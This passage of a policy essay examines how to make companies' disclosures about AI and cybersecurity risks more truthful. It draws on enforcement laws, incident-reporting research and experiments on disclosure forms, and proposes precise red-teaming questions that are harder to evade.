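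This gives contractors a reason not to check their scores, because one that hires a consultant may learn something it then has to report, while one that never asks can keep its high score. The False Claims Act reduces the advantage of not asking by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to find the case. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSE as the ninth settlement under an initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021. The count doesn't measure how many scores are wrong, but nine settlements in more than three years suggest that a contractor faces little risk unless an unhappy employee reports it.

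The Pentagon is now replacing many self-scores with outside certification. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves, but a senior company official had to affirm the result. The second phase, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, requires a certificate from an accredited assessor for many contracts involving sensitive information. Government assessors are due to examine contractors with the most sensitive work from November 2027, and the programme should apply in full a year later.

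The contractor chooses and pays its accredited assessor, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Accreditation alone did not make those auditors accurate. The Pentagon can assess a certified contractor itself, and these assessments could work like Gujarat's repeat readings if they are frequent and unpredictable.

### When companies decide whether a rule applies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. The audit compares the software's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

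The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose software ranks 500 applicants can decide that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than the applicants' CVs. The employer then needs no audit and does not have to tell anyone that it reached this conclusion.

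Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software or decided their software fell outside the definition. The websites don't show which, so the researchers could not calculate a compliance rate.

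The city's own checks revealed little more. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but applicants rejected by software seldom know enough to complain. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

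Higher fines would not solve the main problem, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not expect to be fined. The city could require employers that use screening software to file a short statement explaining why they think the law does not apply to them. Inspectors could then check a decision they currently cannot see.

### What AI laws now punish

Several laws now penalise false statements by AI developers. They differ in which statements they cover and how much a developer can lose.

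| Law | Statements covered | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers, and failure to submit required reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
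| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the European Commission's requests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 for fines |
| EU AI Act, other replies | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities or certification bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | 2 August 2025 |

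SB 53 comes closest to a general ban on lying about AI risk, because it covers any false statement about that risk, including one in a voluntary questionnaire. It also bans misleading statements, so it could apply to selective disclosure. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect a developer that mislabels a figure and corrects it.

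SB 53 fines only large frontier developers, which must have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it does not offer them a share of the penalty as the False Claims Act does. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for misleading the European Commission, but that fine applies to answers the Commission has formally requested, which do not include the company's published model card.

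SB 53 may also encourage vagueness. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes them liable to fines if they don't follow it. A company that promises to run 140 named tests before every release breaks the law if it skips one, so it is legally safer to promise "appropriate testing", which is a hard promise to break. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but leaves much of the detail to the developer. In the earlier model of lies and vagueness, higher penalties for falsehood likewise led the developer to say less. The EU rule discourages vagueness better because it also punishes incomplete answers.

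These laws also require developers to report certain events. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The California reports are confidential, so they may help officials without informing customers.

As of early December 2026, SB 53 has applied for 11 months, the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. None of the three has an enforcement record long enough to show whether developers' answers have become more accurate. Evidence from cybersecurity suggests looking first at incident reports, because developers can satisfy many of the other duties with careful general wording.

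### Whether liability silences honest respondents

Companies often object that punishing false or damaging answers will make them say less. This objection is strongest for voluntary forms, because a developer that can be fined for a mistake in its reply to the OECD, but not for declining to reply, has a good reason not to take part. Liability for false answers therefore works best when companies are also required to answer.

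Incident reports raise a similar problem, since a company that files one may be admitting to a violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power and aviation. It finds that few systems try both to help an industry learn from its mistakes and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals call for different designs. If a company can choose whether to report to a regulator, it may decide not to because it could be fined.

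Regulators can respond by reducing fines for violations that companies report themselves, a remedy Kaplow and Shavell modelled. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since 1995. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, so the company should not profit from the violation.

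In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations under this policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Leniency and the threat of punishment therefore seem to work together, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts.

The same researchers then studied whether companies that confessed deserved leniency. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported their own violations, and that those facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Because reporting was voluntary, the facilities that reported may have been those whose managers already intended to improve. The results are still evidence against the fear that companies would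 confess to small violations to hide a worsening record.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that report their own violations, but those companies may have reported mostly minor ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations they reported were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned record-keeping. An AI developer offered similar terms might readily admit that it filed a test report late, but not that it released a model after a failed test, because that admission could lose it customers even if the regulator reduced the fine.

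Confidentiality can reduce this drawback. US pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from penalties, and Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a body other than the regulator. Through a similar channel, AI engineers could report failures that companies would never put in a public form. Customers would not learn from it which developer's model had failed, so they would still depend on the compulsory reports and on penalties for falsifying them.

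## Tests of question design: what the form itself can change

Rewording a form costs far less than inspecting companies or taking them to court, so it would be attractive if it worked. Few researchers have tested whether it does. Their experiments mostly involved individual programmers and academics with little at stake, and none concerned a company's answers about a dangerous model.

### Prompts inside a documentation tool

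Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, began by reading the documentation of 132 AI models. They wanted to judge how well each document covered a topic, but their raters disagreed too often, so they instead used 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. About 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

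The researchers then built DocML, a tool that shows the headings of a model card next to a programmer's code. It explains each heading, links to good examples and warns programmers about empty sections before they export the card. Programmers can also link a section of the card to the code it describes, which should make mistakes easier to spot.

Sixteen people who had built and shared AI models took part in the test. The researchers told all of them about model cards and gave the tool to eight, chosen at random. Each participant spent about 40 minutes completing one model's documentation and then developing another model. The card they started with contained three statements that contradicted the code, but the researchers did not mention these errors.

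Three of the eight people with the tool, and none of the eight without it, wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used data on race. This is weak evidence, partly because one of the three didn't have the tool until the end of the session, owing to a technical fault. Even if that person is counted, the three would all be in the tool group by chance one time in ten.

In this test, the tool's prompts may have made the cards more complete, but its links to evidence did not measurably improve their accuracy. The eight people with the tool corrected 9 of the 24 planted errors in their group, compared with 10 of 24 in the other group, although seven of the eight had used the links to find the relevant code. They might have done better with more practice.

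### What developers think but don't write down

Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues studied omission more directly in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper. They asked eight developers to imagine designing a model to assess loan applicants or score university applicants. The developers filled in a model card while thinking aloud, and the researchers compared what the developers said with what they wrote. The paper does not compare the card with any other form.

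The developers made nine spoken remarks about people the model might affect and wrote down none of them. They mentioned unwanted consequences 14 times in speech and twice in writing. One developer considered asking loan applicants for their address and called this "a little unethical", but did not record it as an ethical problem. Another said they had removed applicants' age because using it was unfair, but the finished card still listed age as an input. When asked, all eight developers said they had left out nothing relevant.

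The developers made many of their remarks about affected people in an interview afterwards, when the researchers asked about them directly. People usually say more than they write, but the difference also suggests that the card could be improved by asking who is at risk. The broad heading "Ethical Considerations" had not led the developers to name those people in writing. They had no real product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot explain their omissions.

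### A structured form for disclosing AI use

Academic publishers increasingly require authors to disclose how they used AI. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, found explicit disclosures in only two of 100 recent papers. They designed DAISY, an online form that divides AI use into six activities, such as coding, drafting text and making figures. Authors select a level of use for each activity, and the software turns their answers into a statement they can edit.

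In the test, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write. They wrote one disclosure statement unaided and then another with the form. The researchers checked both statements for six items that publishers commonly require.

| Item in the statement | Unaided | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the AI use | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Version of the tool | 19% | 42% |
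| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Extent of use | 13% | 74% |
| Authors' responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

The average statement rose from 1.9 items to 4.4. This is mainly a gain in completeness, though a tool's name and version also make a statement more specific. The comparison favours the form because everyone used it second, after already thinking about the question once. Some of the gain is also automatic, since an author who selects "low" has reported the extent of use. Two other findings are more telling: few authors deleted the extra details when they could edit the statement, and authors felt no less comfortable submitting it.

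Nobody compared the statements with records of what the authors had done. One author first reported using GPT-4o for grammar, then reported with the form that ChatGPT 5.2 had also helped to draft text and revise figures. The form evidently brought out uses that the author had forgotten or left out. But the form gave "ChatGPT 5.2" as an example answer, and ten of the 31 statements named that version. Some of those authors may have copied the example without checking.

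Another participant thought they had nothing to disclose until the questions made them realise that AI translation software might count. A better form can help people who are willing to answer but unsure what the question covers. The experiment provides no evidence about people who want to hide something.

### Signing at the top

A famous experiment seemed to show that changing a form's layout, but not its questions, could make people more honest. According to *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (2012), people cheated less when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The idea was that signing first would make them think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat.

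Two of the experiments took place in a laboratory, with 101 and 60 participants who could overstate their earnings from a task. The third involved 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. This made them look more honest, because drivers can often save money on insurance by understating their mileage.

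Governments began to try the idea on their own forms. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported no effect in six new experiments with 5,794 participants. One of them repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. Five of the paper's seven authors had also written the 2012 paper. *Digital signatures* (2020) reported two further experiments in which no type of signature made people more honest.

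Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that, before anyone signed the new form, the average odometer reading in the insurance data was about 75,000 miles in one group and 60,000 in the other. Random assignment of more than 13,000 customers would almost never produce such a gap. In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Roughly equal numbers of customers had supposedly driven every distance up to 50,000 miles, whereas real mileages cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the paper the following month.

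The replications tested where the signature goes. Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether a pledge is better than none, and some laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making one. Respondents to the Hiroshima questionnaire tick a box to confirm their honesty. This may therefore do some good, but there is no reason to move the box to the top of the form. A signature can also identify the official who is liable for a false answer, which is useful even if signing doesn't make anyone more honest.

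### Boxes, evidence and reasons

DAISY's results support using closed questions for facts that the designer can list in advance. Most authors mentioned the purpose of their AI use without help, but few reported where or how much they had used it until they had a field to fill in. However, respondents may treat the list as complete. DAISY had no category for literature searches, and only three authors added one, yet ten of the 31 said they generally used AI to explore or summarise literature. They may not all have done so for the paper they chose, but an "other" box would at least have prompted them to consider whether they had. The terms beside each box also need definitions, as privacy labels show.

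A form can also require evidence for its most important answers. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, recommends using hashes to track the data behind AI systems. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. If a developer published the hash of its test report on the day of release, a reviewer could later confirm that nobody had edited the report since. The hash would not show that the report was true, and it would be useless unless someone outside the company saw the file.

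Practices and plans need separate boxes because respondents to the first Hiroshima questionnaire often did not clearly distinguish between them. A company could choose between "done for this model", "done for an earlier model" and "planned", with a date for each. It would then be making a definite claim that could turn out to be false, instead of writing an ambiguous paragraph. No experiment has tested how companies would respond to this format.

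Respondents should also have to explain each "not applicable", since some will have good reasons for it. For example, US law prohibits developers from deliberately generating sexual images of children, even to test a model. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on child safety, that developers therefore test substitute concepts or avoid such tests altogether. A developer that cited the law and described its substitute test would give readers useful information. Without an explanation, "not applicable" could also mean that the model cannot produce images or that nobody had considered the risk.

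### Fields filled from records

Software can fill in many fields automatically. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles published test results into one record for each model. It takes the results from a shared repository and model details from public catalogues, and a language model extracts descriptions of the tests from papers and websites. By June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results. The researchers chose automatic collection partly because few people had adopted earlier forms that had to be filled in by hand.

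The system shows that, across the field, about 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and type of score lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers almost none.

It also reveals conflicts that readers of a single report would miss. Three organisations tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on the same set of mathematics problems and got scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

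GPT-5's record also shows that a completeness score can mislead. The documentation was 93% complete for the 64 benchmarks that had an automatically generated description and 11% complete for the rest. This difference came largely from the software-generated descriptions and has no bearing on how carefully anyone tested GPT-5. Reuel and colleagues warn that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor", and they do not use it to grade or rank developers.

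Automatic collection from public sources cannot find a test that a developer kept private, but a form connected to the developer's internal logs could include it. If the testing software entered the model version, date, number of tasks and score, staff could not accidentally copy a result from an older model. Someone would still choose which results to export, so the software should also report the total number of tasks in the log. A developer that disclosed 140 tasks when the log contained 160 would have to explain the other 20.

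### Answers drafted by language models

Some of DAISY's users said they would rather have their usual AI tools write the disclosure. Ahmetoglu and colleagues warn that a language model lacks information about how much help an author received over a whole project, so its statement may read well and still be wrong. A company's risk report has the same weakness if a model drafts it from earlier reports and general knowledge. When someone asks for more detail, the model may supply plausible dates and figures that nobody has checked.

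Machine drafting also means that readers can learn even less from a form's length, fluency and completeness than before. When people wrote model cards by hand, a long card was at least a sign that somebody had spent time on it, but a language model can fill in an entire questionnaire in minutes.

Banning drafts written by language models would be hard to enforce and might not improve the answers. A model with access to the test logs could make fewer mistakes than a policy officer who relies on memory. Ahmetoglu and colleagues recommend separating the decision about what to disclose from the decision about how to word it. On an AI risk form, engineers could first enter the facts, and a model could then write sentences from those facts alone. A named employee would confirm the result. The organisation that receives the forms could also use a language model to look for contradictions between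 answers.

### One question rewritten

A company can truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you conduct red teaming?" if one employee spent an afternoon trying to break one model. The questions in the table would be much harder to evade.

| Question | Evasion it closes | Evasion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you release, and which version did the testers attack? | Reporting tests of an older model | Weakening the safeguards after release |
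| When did the tests take place, and how many hours did staff and outsiders each spend on them? | Presenting a token session as a programme | Using unskilled testers |
| For each danger on this list, have you tested, do you plan to test, or neither? If neither, why? | Presenting plans as practice, or skipping a danger without explanation | Ignoring dangers that are not on the list |
| How many attacks did the testers try, how many succeeded, and what counted as success? | Describing effort without results | Trying easy attacks or defining success narrowly |
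| What result would have stopped the release, and when did you set that limit? | Choosing the limit after seeing the results | Setting a lenient limit |
| How many tests of this version are in your log, and which ones have you left out here? | Reporting only the favourable tests | Keeping tests out of the log |
| Which record supports each answer, and which outsiders may inspect it? | Giving figures with no record behind them | Forging records that nobody inspects |

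A company can manipulate even precise figures. Suppose testers try 4,000 attacks and 90 succeed, a rate of 2.25%. The company could add 36,000 attacks that are easy to block, cutting the rate to about 0.2% even though the same 90 attacks still work. The form should therefore request the number of successful attacks as well as the rate, and how many of those attacks still worked at release.

The rewritten questions are hard to answer with boilerplate, because a sentence about "best practice" does not answer any of them. But as in the earlier model of truth, lies and vagueness, a company that can no longer be vague may lie instead if checks are rare and penalties are low. This makes the last question in the table the most important, but only if an outsider asks to see the records.

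### Small firms and answers written to the test

Detailed forms take time, and a start-up has fewer people than Google to fill them in. DAISY takes an estimated five to ten minutes, and its users found it easy, but they were volunteers describing their own work. A company answering the rewritten questions for a dozen risks and several models would need far longer.

Designers can limit this burden. A firm that has run no tests could say so in one line and skip the questions about results. A firm that builds on another company's model could answer only for what it changed and refer to the supplier's form for the rest. Filling in fields from logs would also save time, although a small firm would first need software that keeps suitable logs. A regulator could also excuse small firms whose products pose little danger and require answers only from developers of the most capable models.

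The other objection is that companies will learn which answers look good. This is partly desirable. If a company starts recording successful attacks because it will have to report the number, its testing has improved. It is a problem when a company changes its answers without changing what it does. Designers can make this harder by leaving out sample answers, which respondents could copy as their own, as some of DAISY's users may have done.

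They could also keep a fixed core of questions and add a few unannounced ones each year. Replacing most of the questions would make answers harder to prepare but also hard to compare over time, as happened with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. Unannounced questions work best alongside checks on a random sample of answers, because a company can invent an answer to a new question as easily as to an old one.
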